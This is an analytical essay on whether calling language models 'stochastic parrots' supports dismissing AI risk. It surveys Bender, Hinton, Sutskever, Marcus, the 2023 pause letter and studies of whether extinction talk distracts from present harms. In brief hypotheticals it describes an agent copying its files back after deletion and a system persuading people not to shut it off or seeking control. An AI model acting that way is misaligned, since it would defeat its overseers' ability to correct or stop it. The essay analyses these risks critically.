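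Whether a language model has access to meaning depends on what meaning is. Weil's profile of Bender, *You Are Not a Parrot*, contrasts her view that words must refer to something in the world with that of Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford. Manning defends distributional semantics, a broader account in which a word's meaning consists of the contexts where people use it. A model trained on text has plenty of access to meaning on Manning's account, but none on Bender's.

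Like Downes, Gyges complains that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning already contains their conclusion, but Gyges makes a better point about the argument's scope. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner given computer code together with tests of what the code does would have "partial grounding". Developers now train models on such material, so by Bender and Koller's standard these models have partial grounding in what code means.

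Whether a model's instructions work does not depend on which account of meaning is correct. Gyges recalls that researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained only on text, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, putting the laptop on top to make a flat surface, and then adding the bottle and the nail. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment was supposed to fail at this sort of problem. Someone who denies that GPT-4 knew what an egg is could still use its instructions to stack the objects.

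*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests this gap between familiar wording and correct behaviour. Models attempted tasks resembling invented languages, in which they had to go against familiar patterns of words to follow the instruction. Even base models succeeded on some of them. The paper presents this as proof that models can abstract from meaning at all, and expressly does not claim "human-equivalent understanding". These are initial findings from a preprint, but a modest conclusion is enough here, since a model can follow instructions without understanding them as a person does.

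*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that a model's speech differs fundamentally from a person's, but warns that "ontological determinations are not determinations about prowess". That is, knowing what kind of thing a system is does not show how good it is at anything.

### Goals and goal-directed action

Similarly, a system can be able to reach a goal without wanting to. The chess program does not want to win, on any ordinary view, but it still produces moves that lead to a win. A text predictor could likewise produce the steps that complete a project without wanting to complete it, if those steps are the most probable continuation of the text it has been given.

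Someone who defends statement 3 can answer that such behaviour would not last. A base model that starts writing a plan may drift into a story about a man writing a plan, because nothing keeps it working toward the outcome. This is a real weakness of systems that only continue text, but developers can add much of the missing persistence. Scaffolding can put the task in the model's input at every step, and *No, really, it predicts next tokens* notes that fine-tuning could make a character's effects more coherent across sessions by making it appear every time. Chat assistants already present much the same character from one day to the next.

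### Harm without intent

A system does not need goals or understanding to pose a catastrophic risk, though the claim that it does sounds most plausible when the danger is a rebellion. A person can supply the intent, as when somebody uses a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon. Gyges gives the political example of the Chinese government using language models for minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities. This harm arises because the technology works, so people who insist that it does not work are badly placed to oppose such surveillance.

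Agentic risk is a harder case, because by definition it involves a system "pursuing ends". A defender of the description can argue that this separates it from an ordinary malfunction. A lift with a broken motor does not hide the fault from the repairman or find another way to go down. People worry about losing control of AI because they imagine a system that resists correction, which seems to require that the system wants something.

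A system can work against somebody without wanting anything, because working against somebody is a way of behaving. A chess program, for example, counters its owner's threats one after another. If an agent kept copying its files to a new computer whenever an administrator deleted them, the administrator would have a problem whether the agent feared deletion or had only learned that copying the files comes next in such a text.

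The dismissal therefore depends on two senses of "goals." A text predictor may well have no goals if having a goal means inwardly wanting something, but a system without inner wants can still be dangerous. If having a goal means acting in ways that keep leading to an outcome despite obstacles, then agentic risk does require goals, but nobody has shown that a text predictor cannot have such goals. Statement 3 is most plausible in the first sense and statement 4 in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

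How a model works internally is still relevant evidence of whether it is dangerous. A system that represents an outcome internally and plans towards it may pursue that outcome in situations unlike any in its training, while one that imitates familiar steps may stop when it has no familiar step to imitate. This difference is a good reason to examine the internal workings of a particular model.

### Seven claims and their bearing on risk

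Another way to test the dismissal is to ask which claim the speaker means. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims and gives each a verdict, from dead to unkillable. The table adds whether each claim, if true, would limit what a model could do.

| Claim | What it asserts | Verdict in the essay | Would it limit the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markovian | The model picks tokens from a record of which tokens follow which | Dead | Yes, severely |
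| Optimization-artifact | Its skills are brittle and collapse on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Yes |
| Unreasoning | It lacks the right internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Only if its answers suffer |
| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed | Dead | Only if it also cannot use new information |
| Teleological | It has no real goals | Ill | Only if its behaviour also lacks direction |
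| Social normative | It cannot answer for what it says, so it cannot take part in giving reasons | Caged and unkillable | No |
| Spiritual | It lacks something beyond computation, such as consciousness or a soul | Unkillable | No |

Brittleness matters most for risk. A model that goes wrong as soon as a situation becomes unfamiliar could hardly carry out a long plan while people were trying to stop it. If today's models were this brittle, there would be good reason to doubt the more dramatic scenarios, but researchers would have to establish this by testing each new model. Brittleness can also cause harm, since an agent that misreads an unfamiliar folder may delete the wrong files.

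The claim that language models don't reason can be a prediction about their abilities or a view about what counts as reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats it as a prediction. He holds that reliable reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules, and according to the essay, he once estimated a roughly 90% chance that current approaches will fail to reach artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the models will run into observable limits. Someone who accepts that a model's answers are correct but still denies that it is reasoning has given no grounds for expecting less harm.

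The claim that a model is frozen is correct about its parameters, which normally stay the same while people use it. But a model can adapt its behavior without changing them. GPT-3 could already adapt to worked examples in its prompt, and an agent receives the result of each action before choosing the next. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the model can try something else.

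The teleological claim comes closest to the legislator's argument, and the essay is inconsistent about it. The essay lists the claim as "ill" in its table but calls it "dead" in the text if it is meant as an empirical claim, citing research that suggests some models develop goal-like internal structures that nobody trained into them. "Ill" seems the better verdict, because research that only suggests this is weak grounds for calling the claim dead. The essay's stronger point is that someone can protect the claim from all evidence by saying that any goal a model turns out to have doesn't count.

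If nobody can hold a model responsible for what it writes, that is a reason to be careful about letting it act, not a protection against harm. A system without a soul could still do anything on a computer that its software permits.

The essay argues that the phrase unites critics with quite different views in a "conflationary alliance", the AI researcher Andrew Critch's term for a coalition held together by an ambiguous word. A critic who thinks the models are simple and one who thinks they need to be held accountable can agree that they are "just stochastic parrots", even though the two would recommend different laws.

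Readers of the essay objected to parts of its classification. The commenter who denied that the 2021 paper equates language models with Markov chains proposed a weaker reading, that before post-training a model only predicts how likely a token is given its context. That claim is correct but no longer describes the models people use.

The same commenter pointed out that there is no entry for grounding, the connection between words and things in the world, which the coconut catapult and bear examples were about. This is a serious omission. Poor grounding could limit a model in practice, for example by making it give confident directions through a building it has encountered only in descriptions. The commenter also mentioned a related argument that nobody can learn about cause and effect from fixed records without trying things out. Whatever its merits, this argument applies less to an agent,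 which can run a command and see what happens.

The commenter's most useful suggestion was to separate descriptive claims from prescriptive ones. Linguists once proposed that only speakers who share a social world could understand language. If this is a descriptive claim, it could be false, and the commenter thinks language models have provided evidence against it. If it instead prescribes how to use the word "understand", then no machine counts as understanding language, whatever it does. A prescriptive claim doesn't predict what a model will do, so it can't support a prediction that the model will be harmless.

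### Are people parrots too?

A common objection to the dismissal is that it would also apply to people. This extends the comparison with evolution in Astral Codex Ten. If being shaped by a task meant doing nothing else, nobody would use contraception or write operas. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* raises the same objection to the charge that a model's skills are only by-products of its training, since human thinking is a by-product of evolution and upbringing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts the consequence, which most people resist, that humans are not general reasoners either.

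After the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman made the comparison more bluntly when he joked, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender answers in *You Are Not a Parrot* that people who badly want language models to be intelligent are willing to lower their view of themselves to match what a model can do.

Bender (2026) develops this reply in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture she gave in February. One slide reads, "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", and the next ones define dehumanization. It includes failing to perceive another person as fully human, acts that express this failure, and the experience of being perceived or treated this way. She defines being fully human as having human rights, an inner life and a point of view, and being known as one's full self. She also quotes Baria and Cross, who argue that comparing brains with computers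 makes the mind seem simpler than it is and the computer wiser.

Bender's clearest example is a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a researcher at Google. He likened language models to deafblind people to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender objects that he cannot show that models have inner lives or relationships, so the analogy likens disabled people, because of their disability, to something plainly not human. She had found the same argument that month in a comment in the journal Nature.

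The reply is strong against anyone who says that people are only text predictors. It does not affect the argument from evolution, which assumes that people have goals and understanding. According to that argument, the inference "shaped by a task, therefore capable only of that task" leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to people, so it is a bad inference wherever anyone uses it. Someone can make this argument while believing that no machine will ever have an inner life.

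Bender also gives a reason for treating people and machines differently. She holds that people learn and use language in relationships, by working out together what each of them means, and that machines don't take part in this. This difference is substantial and bears on whether a chatbot can be a friend or a patient's confidant, but an administrator can't use it to predict whether an agent will delete a database.

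### The opposite error

Refuting the claim that language models cannot be dangerous because they only predict text does not show that catastrophe is likely. The chess program can defeat a person without wanting anything, but nobody needs to fear it. A legislator who put the probability of disaster at zero for that reason would need a different reason to keep that estimate or to choose a higher one.

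Anyone who expects a catastrophe needs separate reasons to think that future systems will pursue goals that bring them into conflict with people, that they will be capable enough to prevail, and that safeguards will fail to stop them. Anyone worried about misuse needs a different argument, about what dangerous people could do with a system's help that they couldn't do without it.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* identifies a weak point in arguments of the first kind. People expect AI systems to become goal-directed for several reasons: customers will pay for systems that get things done, training may favour systems that pursue outcomes, and theorists argue that a consistent decision-maker will behave as if it were maximising something. Each may support a different kind of goal-directedness, and it is unclear whether any of them leads to a "zealous drive to control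 the universe". A company that pays for an agent to book flights wants one that tries another airline when the first is full. Such an agent has a goal in the behavioural sense, but we would need further evidence to show that it would resist being switched off after booking the flight or pursue anything beyond the booking.

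## How have critics of the industry used the phrases against warnings of catastrophe?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper, clashed publicly over the letter that month with people who warn of catastrophe.

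The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the institute added in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay there. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

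The letter opens with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists this research in alphabetical order, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and includes books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell about machines that escape control. But Bender and her co-authors had written about bias, energy use and misled readers, and had not attributed human-competitive intelligence to language models. Their paper was good evidence that AI can do harm, but poor evidence for the letter's claim about systems with that kind of intelligence.

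Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter portrayed AI in a way that benefits the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell also objected that nobody had said what counts as "more powerful" than GPT-4, which anyone enforcing the pause would have needed to know.

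### The authors' statement

On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after her time at Google (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. The four argued that the signatories were worrying about imagined "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the world with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future.

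They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected by these systems to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, and artists whose work companies had taken.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. In their statement, the critics complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but the letter's signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and take over jobs that people find fulfilling, and had called for liability when AI causes harm. Both groups denied that the race between laboratories was inevitable, but they disagreed mainly about what to fear from it.

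The statement mentions stochastic parrots only as the informal name of the 2021 paper, but it applies one of the paper's warnings. It argues that describing software as a mind leads people to trust it too much and misplaces the blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) extends this argument to everyday wording. It recommends asking what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", since the second phrase suggests that the model has skills and leaves out the person using it.

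This is sound advice about responsibility, but it doesn't help anyone predict how a system will behave, just as knowing that owners are responsible for their dogs doesn't help a postman predict whether a dog will bite.

### Three arguments in one article

In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at DAIR, answered such warnings in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

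In their article, they argue first that language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason", and amount to enormous Magic 8 Balls, so the machine that goes rogue is a fantasy. Second, they argue that the warnings serve as advertising. In their view, companies surround themselves with "end-of-days hype", and research that supports it amounts to glorified press releases. Third, they argue that such talk distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, housing discrimination and software that helps employers underpay workers.

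These arguments usually appear together, but each can be true without the others. A company can profit from a correct warning, and one real danger can draw attention away from another. Only the argument about what language models can do depends on describing them as stochastic parrots.

### "The systems cannot do it"

Hanna and Bender support the argument about ability by objecting that nobody could check OpenAI's claim. The company had said that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but it would not let outsiders see that data. That secrecy was a good reason to distrust the claim, but it did not show that the models lacked the ability. Outsiders could also partly make up for not seeing the data by testing the models on new problems they wrote themselves.

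Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's later book, complains that their picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 and has not changed since. According to the review, Bender and Hanna admit that they don't use the technology, which would make it hard for them to notice changes in what it can do.

In KQED's podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls appeals to future models "citations to the future." Sellers admit that a system has problems now but ask to be judged on what it will do later. She says nobody would accept this from a car dealer who excused a car's 35 miles to the gallon because a later model would get 50. Buyers are right to judge a product by what it does now, but a warning about systems that don't exist yet has to concern the future, just as an engineer has to judge an unbuilt dam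 from its plans. Bender can fairly ask what supports such a forecast, but there is no reason to reject it merely for being a forecast.

The argument also covers only language models. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about such models. Even a proof that text predictors are harmless would not cover other designs, or systems that combine a language model with other software.

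### Gary Marcus, a sceptic who signed

Gary Marcus shares much of the critics' low opinion of language models but draws a different practical conclusion. In June 2022, after a Google engineer came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Marcus answered that it was only trying to be the best autocomplete it could be. The following March he signed the pause letter, which he considered imperfect but right in spirit. Two months later, at a US Senate hearing with Altman, he asked for an international agency and for safety reviews, like those for new medicines, before companies release models widely.

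In an essay published the same week as the controversy over the letter, Marcus distinguished the risk from AI in general from the risk of a superintelligent machine. He still saw little connection between language models and superintelligence. But he thought that criminals and terrorists could do great harm with mediocre systems, and that propaganda and terrorism aided by such systems might even lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen. On this view, a stochastic parrot's unreliability is part of the danger, because companies were giving an unpredictable product to hundreds of millions of people.

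Marcus also disagrees with Bender about machines in general. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) quotes his 2015 statement that the brain is a biological computer as an example of a way of thinking she rejects. Someone who believes this has no reason in principle to rule out a thinking machine, but Marcus thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of machine.

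### Does doom sell?

Bender and Hanna begin their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, with a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer held in Washington in late 2023. Schumer asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill everybody, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna write that these estimates come from fantasy, not data. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of a supposedly world-ending technology. They say it makes the technology's builders look almost godlike and lets politicians imagine themselves as heroes saving humanity.

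The critics have a point about estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Informed people give answers anywhere from 0 to 90 percent, so they clearly don't share a method. But their disagreement is no more reason to settle on 0 percent than on 90.

On the podcast, Bender said that a warning can work as an advertisement, because saying a system is so powerful that it will kill us all is "a way of saying it's very powerful". In her view, "doomers" and "boosters" both say that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only about whether it will bring disaster or paradise.

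Bender made the same argument in 2026 in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, an interview about the Spanish edition of the book. Asked whether apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, she said yes. Prophets of doom and boosters both claim that companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to, she said, and this fiction makes customers think they should buy the technology soon. She thinks people need protection from other people who run AI, not from "a magic thinking machine", and wants governments to regulate companies with laws on privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres.

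The two camps do share a premise about how capable AI will become, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to develop it. "Inevitable" is also a poor description of the pause letter, which called for a halt and gave human cloning as an example of a technology that society had stopped.

The advertising argument can show that a speaker has a motive, but not that the speaker is wrong. An arms manufacturer that boasts of how many people its missile can kill may well be telling the truth. To show that a warning is fiction as well as good for business, Bender also needs the argument about ability. She makes it in the same interview when discussing Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Bender calls this work interactive fiction in which "the machine remixes text", and says that being able to combine words doesn't make the machine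 a moral creature.

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe have no product to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so this defence comes partly from the people under criticism, but anyone can check the list of signatories.

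Hanna argued on the podcast that the two camps often consist of the same people. Her example was the lead writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of the endings is human extinction, who she said works at OpenAI. In fact, Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from the company in 2024, a year before the scenario came out, because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Hanna's broader observation has some merit, since many people who work on AI safety do so inside the companies that build AI, but Kokotajlo's case shows that a person's interests can't be inferred from a career in the industry alone.

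It is also unclear whether warnings of doom bring in money. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment and talk of extinction grew together, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they know of no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both. Bender's encyclopedia article attributes the flow of venture capital to a "parlour trick", the illusion of a mind behind fluent text. This gives their explanation some support, because customers can fall for the illusion without hearing any talk of extinction.

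Gebru has asked why anyone should believe people who praise AI's potential, invest heavily in it and then warn of its dangers. Listeners have good reason to be skeptical of what an executive says about his own product, but that includes assurances that it is safe, since he has a commercial interest in giving them.

### Does doom distract?

Bender and Hanna contrast p(doom) with harm already done to particular people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had falsely matched his driving licence photograph to a frame from a video of a theft. Three years later they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and held her for eleven hours. The software in these cases compares faces rather than predicting words, so people can find the arrests outrageous, and want senators to discuss them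 before hypothetical catastrophes, without accepting that language models are stochastic parrots.

People who reject Bender's account of language models make the same argument. Bender had attacked Blaise Agüera y Arcas's comparison of language models with deafblind people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which he co-wrote, also argues that society should concentrate on present problems, such as military misuse of AI.

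Talk of extinction could distract readers from biased software, draw foundation money away from other kinds of research, or lead a legislature to spend its session on the wrong bill. VentureBeat reported that Gebru compared the constant talk of extinction to an attack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it. In the same article, Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, said it also puts social pressure on colleagues who work on current risks.

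The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people from the United States and, in one experiment, also from Britain. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about immediate harms such as bias, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

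The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for that estimate, so a large drop is unlikely. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

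This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightened readers forget about bias. But it covers only people's answers soon after seeing a few headlines, so it doesn't show how years of such coverage affect a newspaper's priorities or a ministry's budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

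In a 2025 position paper, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research with a focus on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Whether this money came at the expense of work on present harms depends on what the foundation would otherwise have funded. If it would have bought mosquito nets, for example, work on biased software lost no funding.

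Attention to one danger can also help with another when the remedy is the same. A company that has to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to test the product, whether the damage is a false arrest or a hospital network disabled by an agent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter also cites, suggests ways in which existing AI could add to existential risks from other sources, even without human-level AI. This too weakens the division between present and future dangers. The Noema essay likewise argues that flawed, "not-so-intelligent" systems are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause mass deaths, for instance if somebody connects one to nuclear weapons.

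Some measures address present harms or catastrophic risks, but not both. A six-month pause in training large models would not have helped Robert Williams, and better pay for the workers who label training data would not stop a system from evading control. The critics raise a legitimate question about priorities when a legislature has time for only one such measure.

### Gebru and Torres on the project itself

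Gebru and Torres (2024) object to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their paper in the journal First Monday, "The TESCREAL Bundle", takes its title from an acronym for seven movements (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Several of these movements hope to improve or surpass human beings through technology. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many fund or carry out research on AI risk.

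Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the movements' own writings and overlapping membership to trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed hereditary worth. They argue that the same discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They say its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres has also compared effective altruists with accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and found their visions of the future "more or less identical".

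A history of this kind can help explain why people want to build AGI and whose interests they neglect. It can't settle whether AGI would be dangerous, because people with bad reasons for warning of a danger may still be right about it. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* also objects to the history, arguing that each label covers a wide variety of views and that, in its author's experience, abstract ideas about future generations rarely guide the daily decisions of people who build technology.

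Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application because they know what it should do. For example, they can check whether a translation program preserves the meaning of thousands of sentences. Nobody can list the checks needed for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they conclude that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

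This argument does not depend on the claim that language models are parrots. It grows stronger as the systems become more capable, because a system that can do more has more ways to go wrong. Someone who fears extinction could accept all of it. The signatories of the pause letter were also alarmed by "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". They hoped that experts could use the pause to work out how to make such models safe, whereas Gebru and Torres doubt that any test could show that they are safe.

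Mitchell has taken a similar position. With Dori-Hacohen and others, she co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which argues that AGI is a bad goal for the field because researchers can't agree on what it is. That year she also co-wrote a paper against building fully autonomous agents. Anyone who doubts that a general-purpose system can pass a safety test also has reason to object to today's chat assistants, which their makers offer for almost any task people can put into words.

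## How have company leaders, investors and governments used them?

The makers of these assistants have used the phrases too. Some argue that predicting text takes real intelligence, while others have told the public that a program that guesses words is nothing to fear.

On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman joked that he was a stochastic parrot. From him, the term was a compliment to the machine, because if people are parrots too, a parrot can be intelligent. Bender objected that such comparisons devalue people. She thought Altman had missed the point entirely, according to Tyson's *LLM?*, a notice for a podcast on which she appeared.

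Altman joked about the label, but he also warned about the dangers of AI. *You Are Not a Parrot* reports that early in 2023 he told a tech industry audience that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He could accept the label and still fear AI because he didn't think the label limited what later systems could do.

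### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in March 2023 that next-token prediction might take a model beyond human ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether a system that learns to predict what people write could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask the model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a model that predicts ordinary people well enough might be able to extrapolate what that person would do.

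Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. In his view, people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out from the text.

In a conversation that month with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. To do this reliably, it would have to follow the clues.

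The example also shows how weak the pressure to follow them can be. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has six suspects, and the culprit's name is a single token. A model that has learned only that one of the six did it gives each name a probability of 1/6 and gets a penalty of 1.79 on that token. A model that solves the case gets a penalty close to zero. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. Predicting commas correctly would reduce the penalty far more, so a model will learn punctuation long before it learns to solve the case.

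Sutskever could answer that developers train models on a vast number of texts, and that weighing clues also helps a model predict court judgments and physics papers. Once a model has mastered punctuation, only harder improvements remain. That is a good reason to expect better predictors to understand more, but it doesn't show how good a predictor must be to solve the murder.

Sutskever was defending his company's research method and didn't claim that it was safe. In the same interview he called researchers' understanding of their models "still quite rudimentary" and said that the more capable a model is, the more confident developers need to be in it before release. He also thought that artificial general intelligence would probably not take exactly the form of the models he was discussing. By November 2025, when he was running another company, Safe Superintelligence, he was stressing the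 models' weaknesses. He said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. The two positions are compatible, because in 2023 he was describing what a model would need to predict well and didn't claim that existing models had it.

### Hinton's reply to "autocomplete"

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* in October 2023, five months after he left Google. He said that people describe the models as "just doing auto-complete", and granted that they predict the next word, but called it crazy to conclude that they aren't intelligent: "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he compared this with a person halfway through writing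 a sentence. A word comes to mind because it fits, he said, and choosing it draws on more or less everything the writer has learned.

Hinton has also attacked the idea that the models store text and paste pieces of it together. At the Ai4 conference he called it "nonsense", according to R&D World, and described a "little language model" he had built in 1985, which predicted the next word in a three-word string. The strings stated facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, such as who was whose mother. The network learned only from these strings, yet some of its internal units came to represent a person's generation. It could then complete most of the few facts that Hinton had held back from training. Knowing the generations helps because the mother of someone in the middle generation must belong to the oldest, whereas a table of which words followed which in the training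 strings would contain nothing about the missing facts.

For CBS, Hinton tested GPT-4 with a riddle. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint only the blue rooms, adding that repainting the yellow ones would waste resources. The model had to combine several facts to get this right, but one correct answer doesn't show how it did so, or whether it could solve a version with a dozen colours and several kinds of fading.

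Hinton bases part of his warning on the view that "these things do understand," as he told CBS. Because they understand, he argues, people need to think hard about what comes next. The legislator argued the reverse, that a text predictor understands nothing and is therefore harmless. Both arguments tie danger to understanding, so anyone who accepts Hinton's argument has a reason to worry less if GPT-4 turns out to understand nothing.

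Other parts of his warning would still hold despite such a finding. When his interviewer suggested that people could simply turn off a malevolent system, Hinton answered that the system would persuade them not to, because it would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. This danger comes from training on human text. Hinton also points out in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), a New Yorker profile, that getting more control helps with almost any goal. A system that reliably pursued goals might therefore seek control whether or not it understood anything, though Hinton told CBS only that a takeover is possible.

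Gary Marcus annotated the CBS transcript with his objections. He concluded in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but "right about what's at stake".

In 2025 the Computer History Museum in California staged a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They debated whether chatbots really understand or only simulate understanding (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). OpenAI has a commercial interest in the view that they understand, since customers will pay more for a program that understands them. But when someone proposes restricting its product, a technology company can also benefit from the impression that the program doesn't understand.

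### "Quite stupid" and free to download

On 18 July 2023, Meta made its language model Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download and modify it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of Britain, defended the decision on BBC radio the next day.

Clegg said that many of the warnings about humanity's survival concerned hypothetical models that could think for themselves and reproduce. *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023), a news agency report in The Irish Times, quotes him as saying that the models Meta was releasing were "far, far, far short of that" and "in many ways they're quite stupid". In the same interview he said that language models join dots in enormous datasets of text and guess the next word, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

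Clegg's reassurance depended on how little the models could do. That was reasonable for Llama 2, which nobody seriously expected to reproduce itself. His reply to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had co-chaired a government review of AI, was weaker. She argued that nobody could regulate Meta's model and likened its release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". The comparison was extreme, but Hall was worried about what people might do with the model, and they could misuse it even though it lacked autonomy.

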